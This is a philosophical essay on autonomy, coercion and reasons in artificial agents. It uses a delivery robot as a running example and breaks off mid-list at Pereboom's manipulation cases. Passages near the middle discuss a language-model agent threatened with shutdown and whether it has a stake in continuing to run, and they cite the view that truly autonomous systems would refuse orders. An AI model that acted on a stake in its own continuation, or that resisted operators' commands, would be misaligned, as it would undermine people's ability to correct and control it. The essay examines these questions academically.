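# Autonomy in artificial agents: un-coerced decision, its dimensions, its emergence, and moral agency

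## What autonomy means for people and for machines

Autonomy is the capacity of an agent to govern itself. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and people have long applied it to provinces, churches, patients and adolescents. Engineers now also apply it to cars, drones and software, and philosophers disagree about whether the word means the same thing when applied to machines. In *The emergence of artificial autonomy* (2015), Fernando da Costa Cardoso and Luís Moniz Pereira made one of the fuller attempts to develop a single concept of autonomy for both people and machines. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree that arises from a system's organisation and its interactions with its environment.

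A delivery robot carries groceries along a pavement to an address that a shop assistant enters. Its software scores possible routes on a stored map by time and risk, counting hazards such as busy crossings and steep kerbs, and picks the route with the lowest total. When the cameras detect a trench across the pavement, the software removes that stretch from the map and computes a new route. The robot decides for itself in the sense that no person chooses its turns or needs to know about them before the groceries arrive. But in another sense it decides very little, because engineers chose how to score the routes, the shop chose the destination, and the robot cannot consider whether the delivery should happen at all.

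### Three uses of the word

Engineers use the least demanding definition of autonomy. The University of Queensland's comparison of the disciplines explains that, in engineering, an autonomous system senses its environment and acts in it to pursue certain goals, performing a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. This definition describes the machine's relation to its operator more than its internal workings. If a shop hired someone to approve each of its robot's turns on a screen, the robot would lose autonomy even though its code hadn't changed. Autonomy in this sense is also specific to a task, so the same robot may find its own way along a pavement but depend entirely on a remote operator at traffic lights.

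Even people who build such systems use the word "autonomy" loosely. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition in the cognitive sciences or in their own field of artificial life, which attempts to synthesise systems with the properties of living things. They noted that roboticists often use the word to mean a machine's self-sufficiency in achieving a certain task. This sense can be called "operational autonomy", and a thermostat arguably has a little of it.

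In medicine, psychology and much of ethics, autonomy concerns how people make decisions. EBSCO's *Autonomy*, a reference article, defines it as an individual's capacity to make rational, informed decisions free from coercion. The doctrine of informed consent applies this definition. A surgeon tells a patient what the operation involves and what may go wrong, and the patient understands and agrees without being threatened. If she agreed without that information or under threat, her decision would not be autonomous, but she would still be an autonomous person. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Autonomy* makes this distinction between autonomy as a capacity of persons and autonomy as a property of single acts. Someone with the capacity may still act non-autonomously on occasion, for example under coercion.

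Autonomy in this second sense also differs from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom concerns the ability to act without external or internal constraints, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. A prisoner who has thought hard about what he values may be autonomous despite having little freedom. The delivery robot on an empty pavement with a full battery is close to the opposite case. Little constrains its movement, but it is hard to say what in its table of route costs would count as an authentic desire.

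It is also unclear whether the robot's choice of a left turn counts as "uncoerced", since an agent can be threatened only if it has something to lose. EBSCO does extend the word "autonomy" to robots that operate independently, but in doing so it drops the reference to coercion and substitutes independence of operation. It thus shifts from the medical sense of the word to the engineering one without telling the reader.

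Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) defined autonomy far more demandingly than either of these accounts. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* he called it the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself" and described the autonomous agent as "subject only to laws given by himself but still universal". The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) quotes both passages and asks whether they can hold for machines.

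Suppose a courier finds a wallet and considers keeping it. Her maxim, or private rule, might be "I keep what I find". Kant has her ask whether she could, in the very act of choosing, will that this maxim hold as a law for everyone. If she could not, reason forbids keeping the wallet, whatever she wants. She is autonomous if she hands it in because her own reason reached that verdict. If she does the same thing out of fear of a camera or hope of a reward, Kant calls her conduct heteronomous, meaning that the law comes from elsewhere. On Kant's view, an autonomous agent is both the author of the law and subject to it. People often overlook one of these two roles and take Kantian autonomy for independence, or for stern obedience regardless of one's wishes.

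The delivery robot follows rules more strictly than any courier, but it fails Kant's test because it cannot judge the rules it follows. Engineers gave it the rule of taking the route with the lowest total in its cost table, and its software has no step for evaluating that rule. People also get rules from others, such as parents and teachers, but Kant's test does not examine where a rule came from. An adult can ask whether she could will a rule she was taught as a law for everyone, and drop it if she could not. The robot can discard a route but cannot reject the cost table as unjust. A machine that could do so would be a much harder case, though the engineering definition of autonomy does not require that ability. The Cape Town piece prefers the term "independence" to "autonomy" for machines, as its subtitle indicates.

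### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, is a wider notion than autonomy. A spider building a web has agency, but whether a machine does depends on what counts as acting. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* adopts three conceptions of machine agency that Johnson and Noorman set out in 2014. Two cause little dispute because they concern artefacts that operate in ways functionally equivalent to human action, such as a robot that brings the groceries as an errand boy once did. Philosophers contest the third, which depends on the autonomy of the supposed agent. In *A Ilusão do que conta como Agente* ("The illusion of what counts as an agent"), Pereira and Cardoso suggest that philosophers facing such questions should sometimes set aside critical analysis and study how categories form, as an anthropologist would.

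A moral agent is a being whose acts others can judge right or wrong as its own. *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* gathers the standard definitions, including that moral agents are "expected to meet the demands of morality" and that others may hold them responsible. It also reports that philosophers generally require a moral agent to be able to choose its acts freely and to understand right and wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients.

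Children become moral agents by degrees. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. A six-year-old who hits her brother, knowing she should not, is already open to some blame, though not to criminal punishment. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched children play games and questioned them about the rules. He described a gradual shift from a heteronomous stage, in which children see rules as fixed and set by adult authority, to an autonomous stage, in which they see rules as agreements that the players may revise.

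A dog pursues goals with skill and can be wronged, as when someone kicks it for amusement, but if it bites a visitor, people hold the owner responsible rather than the dog. Some biologists and philosophers still see at least the beginnings of moral conduct in the empathy of other primates and in the way some social animals punish those who break the group's norms. Their opponents reply that similar behaviour can come from quite different inner processes, so punishment among chimpanzees may not be the same thing as punishment among people. The same objection can be made about any machine whose behaviour looks moral.

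Cardoso and Pereira begin with such grey cases, including children, people who are mentally ill or intoxicated, and intelligent animals. They complain that few philosophers notice these cases and that autonomy is still treated as a special mark of human beings. They argue that artificial agents will enlarge the grey area. A machine would be an unusual addition, because it might conceivably become a candidate for moral agency while nobody had any reason to think that it could suffer or be wronged. A child, by contrast, is a moral patient before becoming an agent.

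### Why the definition matters

Kant held that autonomy makes human beings answerable for what they do and is the basis of their dignity, and so of what others owe them. Cardoso and Pereira, following the historian of philosophy J. B. Schneewind, present this view as the end of a long reaction against the idea of morality as obedience to a divine order. Modern philosophers moved the source of moral authority inside the person, and Kant put self-legislation at the centre. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer do not base moral standing on autonomy, because they hold that the capacity to suffer is enough to make a being matter morally. Autonomy is still largely tied to responsibility, however, and calling a being autonomous in Kant's sense still implies that it answers for its own acts.

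Careless use of the word can therefore confuse people about who is to blame. Suppose the delivery robot rolls into a cycle lane and knocks someone down. "The robot decided to cross" may be an accurate report in the engineering sense, since no operator was steering, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. If a listener takes it in Kant's sense, it gives the company that programmed how the robot chooses routes an excuse that the facts do not support. Even when everyone speaks carefully, a related problem remains. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* describes "retribution gaps", cases with strong evidence that a machine caused a harm, in which people feel the urge to punish somebody but there may be no appropriate human to punish.

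### Cardoso and Pereira's proposal

Cardoso and Pereira wrote their chapter in a computer science laboratory at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, for the collection *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology*. They think the Kantian picture obscures both ethics and human beings, partly because they agree with the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe that its notion of duty conceals an older belief in morality as a divine gift. They propose to detach autonomy from free will, to let it vary by degree along three dimensions borrowed from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and to treat it as emergent, meaning that it comes from how parts interact. They offer two sets of computer models instead of an a priori argument. One models populations of agents playing games of cooperation, and the other models a robot knight trying to rescue a princess. They concede that these programs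 stand low on the scale of autonomy, which is why the chapter's subtitle refers to "foothills". They want to analyse how autonomy emerges in artificial agents and to ask how this should change the understanding of autonomy in people. The objection that the programs are far too simple to be moral agents therefore does not address the claim about human autonomy, though that claim still needs the programs to show something that reflection alone would not.

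Their argument centres on acting on reasons and motives "taken as one's own", a formula from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin that does not mention coercion. Pereira's later writing on machines often uses "autonomy" in a less demanding sense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Autonomy and Emerging Needs*, Pereira and Lopes (2020) adopt the functional standpoint of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which one must assume that a machine is "thinking autonomously" if a person cannot distinguish its answers from a human being's. Their examples include programs that trade on the stock market without human intervention. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira writes of learning algorithms that extract patterns from data, use them to compose future situations, and decide and act without human guidance. Most of this is operational autonomy, and the imitation game tests only answers, so neither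 establishes that a machine has reasons it takes as its own.

A definition meant for both people and machines has to be stricter than the engineers' standard, which a thermostat may meet, and looser than Kant's, which a good deal of human conduct would not meet. One way to define it is to combine the condition about coercion from the general reference works with the condition about reasons from Cardoso and Pereira. Autonomy is then the capacity to decide and act on one's own reasons, without coercion, in a given context, and an agent can have more or less of it. The definition includes context because a patient may be able to decide about a blood test but unable, that same afternoon, to weigh the risks of joining a drug trial. It doesn't settle what would count as the delivery robot's own reason, or whether freedom from coercion means anything for a machine with nothing to lose.

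## When a machine's decision counts as un-coerced

Coercion requires a target that makes decisions. A wall can stop a falling rock but cannot coerce it, because the rock is not choosing anything. Most accounts of coercion also require a target that can lose something. Whether a machine's decision can be un-coerced therefore depends on what counts as a decision, what coercion consists of, and the setting in which someone asks.

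### Deciding and reacting

The grocery robot has a rubber bumper with a switch behind it that cuts power to the wheels when the bumper touches something. This is a reaction, because nothing in the circuit represents an alternative to stopping. The route planner, by contrast, compares scores for several possible routes before it sends one to the wheels. If an engineer doubles the penalty for steep kerbs, the robot may turn left at a corner where it turned right yesterday, even though the street and the camera image are the same.

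In a thin sense, a system decides when it represents at least two options, evaluates them by some standard, and acts as it does because of that evaluation. This definition does not require consciousness, and a chess program meets it easily. Harder cases include the many robots that steer with a neural network, which scores each steering angle based on a camera image. The scores rank the options, but the network need not represent where any of them leads. Human behavior covers the same range. Snatching a hand from a hot pan is a reaction, comparing two job offers is part of a decision, and returning a tennis serve is something in between.

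This difference determines which kinds of coercion can work on a system. In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which controls a person's bodily movements by force, from volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation, usually through threats, so that she must act to avoid harm. A thief who lifts the robot off the pavement uses force, which would also work on an object that makes no decisions. A threat works by making one option look worse than another, so it has no effect on a system that doesn't compare options.

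### How a threat coerces a person

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from an article that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He tried to list the conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for one party to coerce another into not doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces them to six. Suppose a man hands a pharmacist a forged prescription and tells her that he will burn down her shop if she calls the police. He coerces her if:

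1. he aims to keep her from choosing to call the police;
2. he communicates a claim to her;
3. his claim indicates that, if she calls, he will do something that makes calling less desirable to her than not calling;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not call;
6. she refrains partly to make the fire less likely.

Small changes to the story show how the conditions work. If she calls the police anyway, the man has only attempted coercion, according to most theorists, who hold that coercion has to succeed to count as coercion. If she believes him but stays silent because she hates paperwork, he has not coerced her, because the threat played no part in her decision. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's article, includes the further condition that ignoring the threat would leave the target worse off. In Nozick's example, a listener says he will turn off his hearing aid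 if the speaker utters another word. The speaker may well fall silent because there is no longer any point in talking, but the listener has not coerced him, because continuing to talk would not have harmed him.

These conditions do not yet separate threats from offers. A travel agent who gives holidays only to people who pay also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. The usual solution is to compare the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise have gone for the recipient. The travel agent is making an offer, because people who keep their money don't normally get a free holiday. The man is making a threat, since calling the police would not normally lose a pharmacist the shop.

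"Normally" is ambiguous. In another of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, because it improves on the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which correctly makes this proposal a threat. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to using the normal course of events at all. He points out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

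Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) builds the moral comparison into the definition. For him, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The pharmacist has a right not to have her shop burned, and few people would expect her to sacrifice it over one forged prescription, so the man coerces her. If he had threatened to scratch her car, he would still have wronged her, but she could reasonably have picked up the phone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepts several baselines and chooses among them depending on what is at issue.

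Other philosophers keep morality out of the definition. They argue that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even though the threat is legitimate. One of them, Serena Olsaretti, holds that a choice is involuntary when a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, and she judges acceptability by an objective list of needs. Combining her test with Kiener's category of physical force gives a workable general definition of coercion as getting an agent to act by force, or by a threat that leaves it no acceptable alternative.

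### What a machine would need

Suppose that someone threatens to smash the grocery robot if it uses a certain alley. The robot's planner could in principle count the threat against the alley and choose another street. In a functional sense, the threat has then made the alley "less desirable" to the robot. But it is much less clear that being smashed would leave the robot itself worse off. The shop would lose money and the customer would lose her dinner. Unless the robot has interests apart from theirs, the vandal is coercing the shopkeeper, much as someone who threatens to smash a window coerces its owner.

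A machine would also need something like a will that others can bend. Research on software agents offers a modest substitute. *Bounded autonomy* (2007) summarises an account by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi in which agents have goals and can adopt one another's. One agent can influence another to adopt a goal that serves the first, even when the goal is not in the second agent's interest. A rival firm could do this to the grocery robot by broadcasting a false report of a road closure, so that the robot takes the long way round and leaves the short route clear. But this is deception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving a person a false warning seems different from coercing her, though it arguably violates her autonomy. People who want to divert a robot usually have to deceive or override it, because few robots can understand a threat.

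The choice of baseline makes the largest difference. A predictive baseline is easy to supply. The shop charges the robot every night, so a proposal to leave it uncharged would make its situation worse than usual. Wertheimer's baseline depends on what others owe the robot. If they owe it nothing, no proposal can leave it worse off than it ought to be, and nobody can coerce it by threats. His account seems to imply that only a moral patient can be the target of a coercive threat. On Scott Anderson's account, the target has to meet fewer conditions, because coercion consists in using a marked difference in power to constrain what another can do. A gang that boxes the robot in with rubbish bins fits that description fairly well, provided the robot counts as an agent.

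### The argument that programming is coercion

A sceptic may think these details beside the point, because a program settles everything a machine does. The argument has this form:

1. A program, together with its inputs, determines everything that a programmed system does.
2. To determine what a system does is to coerce it.
3. So a programmed system never makes an un-coerced decision.
4. Autonomy requires un-coerced decisions.
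5. So no programmed system is autonomous.

Random number generators and machine learning complicate the claim that programs determine a robot's behaviour, but they do little to show that its decisions are un-coerced. A random choice is no more the robot's own than a calculated one, and engineers wrote the learning procedure too. The weak step in the argument that programmed robots are coerced is the claim that determination is coercion.

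Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, treated coercion as one kind of necessity among several, the kind in which one agent forces another so that it cannot do the contrary. He also described violence as what goes against "the inclination of a thing". A program does not go against the robot's inclination, because the robot had none before an engineer installed the program. Nozick's conditions lead to the same result. The pharmacist already has a view about calling the police when the man walks in, and the man's threat changes how calling compares with staying silent. When a programmer writes a robot's first cost table, the robot has no earlier view to change.

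Equating being determined with being coerced also implies too much about people. If genes, upbringing and circumstances determine what people do, then the pharmacist is coerced every day of her life, even when nobody threatens her. The word "coerced" would no longer distinguish the day of the threat from any other day, and courts and hospitals need that distinction. Someone may still hold that determinism rules out deserved blame, but that is a claim about free will rather than coercion.

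The sceptic can reply that programmers are people and genes are not. Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing, so the argument may apply to machines but not to human beings. This is a better argument, but coercion requires more than a personal cause. A father who deliberately raises his daughter to love the violin does not thereby coerce her into practising when she is thirty. Deliberate shaping may still damage autonomy as manipulation, and a robot whose designers chose its goals is more open to that charge.

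Reprogramming a working machine is closer to coercion than programming a new one. If an intruder rewrites the cost table overnight so that the robot brings groceries to his flat, he overrides a standard the robot was already using. Even so, this is more like drugging someone to give them new desires than like robbing them with a threat, because the intruder replaces the robot's standard, whereas a robber exploits the values his victim already has.

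### Whether "un-coerced" is trivially true of machines

Even if we reject the sceptic's argument, the machine may meet the condition only trivially. If "un-coerced" means only that nobody is coercing the thing, then every machine without a will qualifies, as does a paving stone, and the condition rules nothing out. If it means that someone could have coerced the thing but did not, then the machine must be capable of being coerced. The grocery robot probably isn't, so it would be neither coerced nor un-coerced.

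Some political philosophers' ideas about freedom lead to the opposite problem. Philip Pettit regards a person as unfree if somebody else can impose his will on her choices at any time, even if he rarely does. By that standard, a robot with a remote stop button would be unfree on every trip, including trips when nobody pressed it. Almost every machine in use would then fail the condition, so it would again not distinguish between them.

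Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) analyse the language of robotics and conclude that engineers use "autonomy" descriptively, while the word has a normative use in human life and societies. Coercion usually has normative consequences too. It invalidates a patient's consent and reduces the blame due to someone who damages property under threat. No such consequence follows for the robot, because it had no consent to give and nobody would have blamed it.

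For a machine with no interests, "un-coerced" can sensibly mean that no outside party blocked or replaced the option its own procedure had selected. Engineers can often check this in the machine's logs, and the result can guide an investigation. If the robot hit a cyclist while a remote operator was steering, investigators should look at the operator's choices before the planner's. This descriptive sense is much weaker than the word's meaning for a patient or a pharmacist.

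Cardoso and Pereira observe that artificial agents are becoming freer from direct human intervention, and hold that this independence is "necessarily associated" with recognising aspects of self-governance. Independence from intervention is too weak to support that step, because a wind-up toy crosses the floor without intervention and does not govern itself. Independence may be a reason to look for self-governance in a machine, but evidence of self-governance has to come from how the machine selects its actions.

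### Four hard cases

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. It compares a reading with a number, not one course of action with another, so it reacts rather than decides. Turning the dial or holding a lighter under the sensor changes its behavior but does not coerce it, so it is "un-coerced" only in the trivial sense. A thermostat that forecasts the cost of several heating schedules and picks the cheapest does make decisions in the thin sense, though it still has nothing to lose.

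Whether a hard-wired prohibition coerces a robot depends partly on how engineers implement it. Suppose they forbid the grocery robot to enter cycle lanes. They might delete the lanes from its map, so that the planner never scores a route through one. The prohibition is then part of how the robot decides, as it is for a person who never considers stealing from her friends. Or they might leave the lanes on the map and add a separate circuit that cuts the motor whenever the planner picks a route through one. This looks more like force, because something other than the planner physically blocks the option it selected. But the planner and the circuit sit in the same casing, and the same engineers installed both. Anyone who treats the circuit as part of the robot will say that the robot restrained itself.

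A similar difference arises when a robot receives an order that conflicts with its goal. For example, a delivery robot is on its way to a customer when an operator tells it to return to the depot. If its software ranks operators' commands above deliveries, the order makes returning the best option, and the robot's own procedure selects it. Few people would call a shop worker coerced in a comparable case, where she leaves the till because the manager asks her to unload a van. If the command instead bypasses the robot's planner and drives the wheels directly, the operator overrides the robot, and returning to the depot is not the robot's decision.

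In *The paradox of autonomy*, Riegler (2008) argued that genuinely autonomous systems would not accept orders. As self-organising machines became highly autonomous, their goals would become completely independent of human goals, and instructing them would become impossible. People cannot meet this standard. A nurse works assigned shifts and takes instructions from doctors, but she remains autonomous because she can assess an instruction and refuse a dangerous one. A robot that gives every command top priority cannot do this, which makes it less autonomous even though nobody coerces it.

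The threat of being switched off comes closest to the robbery that philosophers of coercion usually discuss. An ordinary delivery robot fails Nozick's conditions because it cannot understand the threat. A language-model agent (a large language model connected to tools and run in a loop to pursue a task) can at least process it. Suppose such an agent controls the grocery robot, and someone tells it he will switch the robot off if it uses the alley. The agent predicts that a switched-off robot delivers nothing, so it picks another street. Nearly all of Nozick's conditions then hold in a functional sense.

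It is still unclear whether the machine would be worse off if the man in the alley carried out his threat. Shutting it down would prevent the delivery, but that may not harm the machine itself, whereas a person threatened with death could lose her life as well as fail to complete her errand. The man has influenced the machine's decision by threatening it, but whether he has coerced it depends on whether it has any stake in continuing to run. Its change of route doesn't show that it has, because a planner whose only goal was to deliver the groceries would make the same change.

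### Autonomy from whom, and in what

The cut-off circuit in the cycle-lane case showed that a verdict can change with the boundary someone draws around a system. More generally, a system is autonomous about some matter with respect to some other party, so "the robot is autonomous" is incomplete in the same way as "the shop is nearby". The grocery robot is autonomous with respect to the shop assistant about its turns, but not about the address. It has no autonomy with respect to the engineers about how to weigh a steep kerb against a busy crossing.

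Autonomy from people can also mean several things. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes a machine's independence from direct human intervention, from continuous human oversight and from explicit human instruction. A machine can have one kind of independence without another. If an operator watches a robot without touching the controls, the robot is free from intervention but not from oversight. A robot that nobody watches may still be following turn-by-turn directions that somebody wrote.

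An agent's autonomy also depends on its setting. Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier (2012), in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents*, describe autonomous agents as ones that decide and act in a given context or environment, under the constraints of a domain. When snow hides the kerbs, the grocery robot may have to wait for a remote operator on a street it handled alone the day before. In a block of flats, it may need a passer-by to press the lift button. *Bounded autonomy* summarises Conte and Castelfranchi's account, in which such dependence on other agents and on the world is one limit on an agent's autonomy. People's autonomy varies with the setting too, as when a surgeon who runs an operating theatre has to follow the cabin crew's instructions on a flight.

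Finally, whether a machine's decision counts as un-coerced can depend on the level of description. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders called this the "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features of a system to observe. A customer who observes only addresses and arrivals can accurately say that the robot finds its own way, even though an engineer who reads the cost table, the map and the sensor data can work out each turn in advance.

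A more radical view treats autonomy as a tool that people use to understand, describe and organise the world, with a meaning that depends on the conceptual framework and social context. If so, the autonomy of artificial agents would have many limits, which would move as frameworks and practices changed. Better technology also could not by itself put machines on a level with people. If people came to treat the two as equally autonomous, they would be making a normative choice that they could have made differently.

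One objection is that this makes autonomy depend on the observer's choice. If the grocery robot injures a cyclist, the company can choose a level at which the robot decided, while the cyclist's lawyer can choose one at which the company's cost table determined what it did. The literature gives some grounds for this worry. Floridi and Sanders used levels of abstraction to argue that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

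Part of the objection can be answered by comparing autonomy with motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and neither fact depends on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once someone has specified the matter, the other party and the level of description, the facts determine whether the robot was autonomous. One such fact is whether the operator could have stopped it before the collision.

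To choose which question to ask, *Strictly Human* proposes studying the human activity before the technical system that plays a role in it. The paper describes an activity by its overall goals, the norms that govern it, and the steps people take to achieve the goals and follow the norms. Delivering groceries on public streets includes a norm against running people over, so an inquiry into the collision has to use a level at which the penalties in the cost table are visible. The company cannot choose a coarser level merely because that suits it better. People may still disagree about the goals and norms of an activity, especially a new one, and when they do, examining the robot more closely will not settle how much autonomy to ascribe to it.

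## Acting on one's own reasons without free will

An agent can decide without being coerced and still not act on its own reasons. Nobody threatens the grocery robot on an ordinary trip, but its reasons for turning left may belong to the engineers who wrote its cost table. Many philosophers would add that no machine can have its own reasons, because machines lack free will, the control over one's choices that they think is necessary to deserve praise or blame. Cardoso and Pereira reply that autonomy does not require free will.

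A story from the philosopher Galen Strawson illustrates what is at stake. You reach a shop with your last ten-pound note, meaning to buy the only cake left, and someone on the steps is collecting money for Oxfam. It seems entirely up to you whether you give the money away, buy the cake or walk off. If autonomy requires this power to choose to be as real as it feels, it is hard to see how a program could be autonomous, and not much easier to see how a brain could be.

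### The case for separating the two

Cardoso and Pereira do not number the steps of their case, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The tradition from Descartes to Kant ties autonomy to a kind of freedom in which reason alone moves the will, detached from passions, interests and circumstances.
2. This tie makes autonomy look like "magic", in Margaret Boden's word, because no natural process seems able to produce such a will.
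3. The tie rests on a picture of human beings as separate from the rest of nature.
4. That picture is false, because human beings evolved and their decisions depend on their senses and their surroundings.
5. The tie makes autonomy all or nothing, so it excludes by definition any child, animal or machine that has only some of it.
6. Ethics and computer science need a concept of autonomy that covers more kinds of agent and comes in degrees.
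7. So they should define autonomy without free will.

The premise about magic is weaker than it looks. Boden wrote only that autonomy "can seem to be close to magic", and whether it does depends on what free will is. Compatibilists, who think that free will is consistent with determinism, describe it as an ordinary natural capacity, such as the capacity to act on one's considered judgement. Anyone who accepts this view could keep free will in the definition without any magic. Cardoso and Pereira come close to it late in the chapter, where they compare the brain to a computer whose software comes to control the hardware, and remark that some people call this "free will". They seem to be rejecting only a will that stands outside nature.

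The premises that people are evolved animals and never purely rational imply that nobody has the autonomy Kant described. They don't show that autonomy is something more modest than Kant thought, because a reader could instead conclude that nobody is autonomous.

The argument depends mostly on the premises about degrees. A definition that classes a six-year-old with a paving stone ignores a difference that parents and doctors need. But this problem comes from the Kantian version of freedom, and other versions need not cause it. Descartes, in a passage that Cardoso and Pereira quote, treats freedom as a matter of degree. The more strongly he inclines in one direction, the freer his choice, and indifference between options is "the poorest kind of freedom".

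The remaining proposal is about how to use the word "autonomous", and its merit depends on what the new use makes possible. One consideration in its favour is that people already use the word to draw a distinction that does not depend on free will. Surgeons call a patient's decision autonomous when the patient has thought the operation over, but not when the patient is too confused to follow the explanation. They would still need that distinction if philosophers proved that nobody has free will, and would have no reason to stop using the word for it.

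### Dworkin's second-order capacity

Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy fits this use. In a 1988 passage that Cardoso and Pereira quote, he calls it a "second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences" and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

A man craves a cigarette after dinner, which is a first-order desire. He also wishes that he did not crave cigarettes, which is a second-order desire because its object is another desire. So he stops keeping cigarettes in the house and goes for a walk when the craving comes. His brother thinks just as hard about his own smoking and decides that the pleasure is worth the risk. Both men exercise the capacity that Dworkin describes. A toddler who wants a biscuit does not, because she has no view about whether to want biscuits. This difference would remain even if physical causes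 determined every step of the men's reflections.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, set a stricter condition: a person was autonomous only if he identified with the influences that motivated him and the process of identification met certain procedural constraints. A man who endorsed his smoking only because a hypnotist told him to would presumably fail those constraints. The 1988 formula requires a capacity rather than its successful use, so a smoker who tries to quit and fails can still be autonomous.

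Cardoso and Pereira also take from Dworkin the idea that freedom belongs to particular acts, while autonomy is a more general capacity. A loss of freedom can even serve autonomy, as when Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He is then not free to go to them, but the ropes hold him to his own judgement about which of his desires should move him.

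Dworkin's account faces a regress objection. If the smoker's craving is his own only once he endorses it, something must also make the endorsement his own, and appealing to third-order desires only moves the problem up a level. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses. Structural accounts, such as those of Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, are based on how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural accounts, such as those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, are also based on how the person came to have them. The choice between them matters a great deal for machines, because someone else gives a machine its first attitudes.

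Cardoso and Pereira adopt the capacity for reflection from Dworkin's definition of autonomy but do not restrict the definition to persons. They call this capacity "reflective self-regulation" over whatever an agent can reach in its context, and add that it is typically conscious. They explain that Dworkin refers to persons because he wants a standpoint from which to judge some experiences worthier than others. Cardoso and Pereira instead want to discover which psychological capacities make a being autonomous, and a definition that admits only persons would decide in advance whether machines qualify. Removing the restriction does no harm as long as the definition still requires the capacity for reflection.

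### "One's own" as a cycle

Cardoso and Pereira do without the concepts of free will and persons, so they need a new account of what makes a reason an agent's own. On a common account, described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, a desire is truly a person's own if they identify with it or endorse it after critical reflection. Cardoso and Pereira suggest a simpler account, in which "one's own" refers to the capacity to carry out a cycle of observing, thinking and acting. They take this cycle from the computer scientist Robert Kowalski.

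*Computational Logic and Human Thinking* (Kowalski, 2010) illustrates the cycle with Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow. The fox has a standing goal of getting food and eating it whenever she becomes hungry. Observing that she is hungry triggers this goal, and she reasons backwards that she can have food if she is near some and picks it up. Then she observes that a crow has cheese. She believes that she will be near the cheese if the crow sings, and that the crow will sing if she praises it. So she praises the crow, tries to pick up the cheese, observes that she has failed, tries again, and eats.

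In a modest sense, the fox acts on her own reasons. Her hunger, goals and beliefs lead her to flatter the crow, so any explanation of why she did it has to refer to them.

But much simpler things also run the cycle. Kowalski (2011), in *Maintenance goals as the driving force of life*, includes a heating thermostat and says that the cycle is common to all agents, "no matter how primitive or how sophisticated". For some of them, thinking is little more than triggering a stored response to a stimulus. If running the cycle were enough for acting on one's own reasons, a thermostat would be doing so when it switched on the heating.

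Cardoso and Pereira could answer that they mean a more demanding cycle. In the version they quote, thinking includes explaining observations and planning to achieve goals, and a thermostat does neither. But the fox still qualifies. She has first-order goals and pursues them well, but she never asks whether she ought to want the cheese, whereas the smoker and his brother reflect on their desires. The replacement for "one's own" therefore leaves out the reflection that Cardoso and Pereira set out to keep.

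In another of Kowalski's examples, an imaginary designer wants a wood louse to live as long as possible and have as many children as possible. She derives rules from these goals, such as "if the louse is threatened with attack then the louse runs away", and builds only the rules into the louse. The louse then behaves as though it cared about survival, but only the designer represents survival as a goal. Kowalski suggests that people are like both the louse and the designer. They act from habit much of the time, but they can also work out what a habit is for and change it.

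Knowing the reason for a rule matters when something goes wrong. A passenger on the London Underground who knows only the rule "if there is smoke, press the alarm button" may press a broken button and sit down again, while one who knows that the point is to get help will look for another way to get it.

The grocery robot is more like the louse. Its cost table penalises busy crossings because the engineers wanted to prevent injuries, but nothing in the robot represents that purpose. A more sophisticated robot might represent it, notice that a crossing with a low penalty keeps producing near misses, and raise the penalty. It would then have its own reason for avoiding the crossing, in a sense much closer to Dworkin's. The aim of preventing injuries would still have come from the engineers, but every agent eventually runs out of justifications, a person as easily as a louse. Kowalski observes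 that a critic could go on for ever asking what purpose the louse's highest goals serve.

A better condition than running the cycle is that an agent's reasons are its own to the extent that it represents the goals behind its actions and can revise those goals in light of its other goals and what it learns.

### Values that someone else installed

A machine that revises its goals still does so by standards that its designers gave it. The manipulation argument, which philosophers developed to attack compatibilism, can be turned against any such machine. Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, and in each of them Professor Plum decides to kill White for his own advantage:

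- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish and leads him to the decision.
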